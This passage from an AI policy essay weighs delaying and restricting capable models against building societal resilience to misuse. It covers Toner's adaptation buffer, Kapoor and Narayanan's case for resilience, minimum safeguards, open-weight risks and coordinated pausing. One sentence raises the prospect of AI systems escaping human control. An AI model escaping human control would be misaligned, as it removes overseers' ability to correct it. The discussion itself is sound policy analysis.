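### Using the delay to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that reaching a given level of AI ability costs less over time. The first model to reach it may need one of the world's largest computing clusters, but a couple of years later a gaming computer may be enough. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. A policy that tries to keep a given ability from everyone therefore requires monitoring more and more people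 and becomes less effective over time.

Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She wants governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, build up the capacity to make vaccines quickly, and help power and water operators improve their security. She supports delaying open releases to make the buffer longer and wants better forecasts so that preparation can begin earlier, but she objects to making permanent restriction the main plan.

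Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will be enough. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

A buffer of four to seven months also helps much more with software than with biology. A software fix takes three to five months to reach a business, by the estimate discussed earlier, so a well-organised effort could repair a good share of the flaws in time. Nobody can build vaccine factories or a national system for detecting diseases in seven months. Preparation for biological threats has to begin years before the dangerous model exists, so forecasts are more useful than a short delay.

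In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", argue that restricting models depends on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a cheaper way to train models, the restriction fails, and a society that relied on it will be unprepared. They argue that resilience spreads defences across many places and helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

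Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws faster than people can. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and the tools became a normal part of defence. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers once brought down major websites. They also worry that to enforce restrictions seriously, a government would need power over which models and research people may publish.

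Society learned to live with computer worms by suffering from them and then improving its software. This history is less reassuring about a threat that could kill millions the first time. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments can already make the physical steps of a biological attack harder. That is good advice, but they concede that governments have done little to follow it. They blame the American government's struggle to pass laws, find money and coordinate its agencies, which they think is partly why restricting a few companies looks so attractive.

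That concession weakens their case against delay, because a few more months may be worth having if resilience is the better policy but nobody is building it. It also weakens the case for delay, since months that nobody uses to build resilience only postpone the risk. Both sides therefore need investment in resilience. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) present adaptation as a complement to controlling models, and argue that it becomes more important as the number of developers grows and control becomes less feasible.

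### Common minimum safeguards

An attacker can pick whichever model is easiest to misuse, and FAR.AI found large differences between companies' safeguards in its tests. Raising every developer's safeguards to a decent minimum could therefore reduce misuse more than a delay by the most careful company, and users wouldn't have to wait for the models.

Minimum safeguards for closed services can't cover open models, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. Developers of open models would instead have to leave dangerous knowledge out during training or withhold the weights of models that fail a test. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety for open models, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

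The minimum could include a shared rule for pausing. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that frontier developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and that when one developer's model fails, that developer and the others all pause related work. A company that reports a dangerous result would lose less ground to its competitors. The scheme addresses the cap in the worked estimate, but only if companies trust one another's tests and the developers of open models take part.

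That would have to include Chinese developers. American and Chinese experts in a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University have examined whether their governments could cooperate against misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups. Amodei thinks China might accept the narrow agreement on biological weapons that he proposes, because it also has an interest in preventing such attacks.
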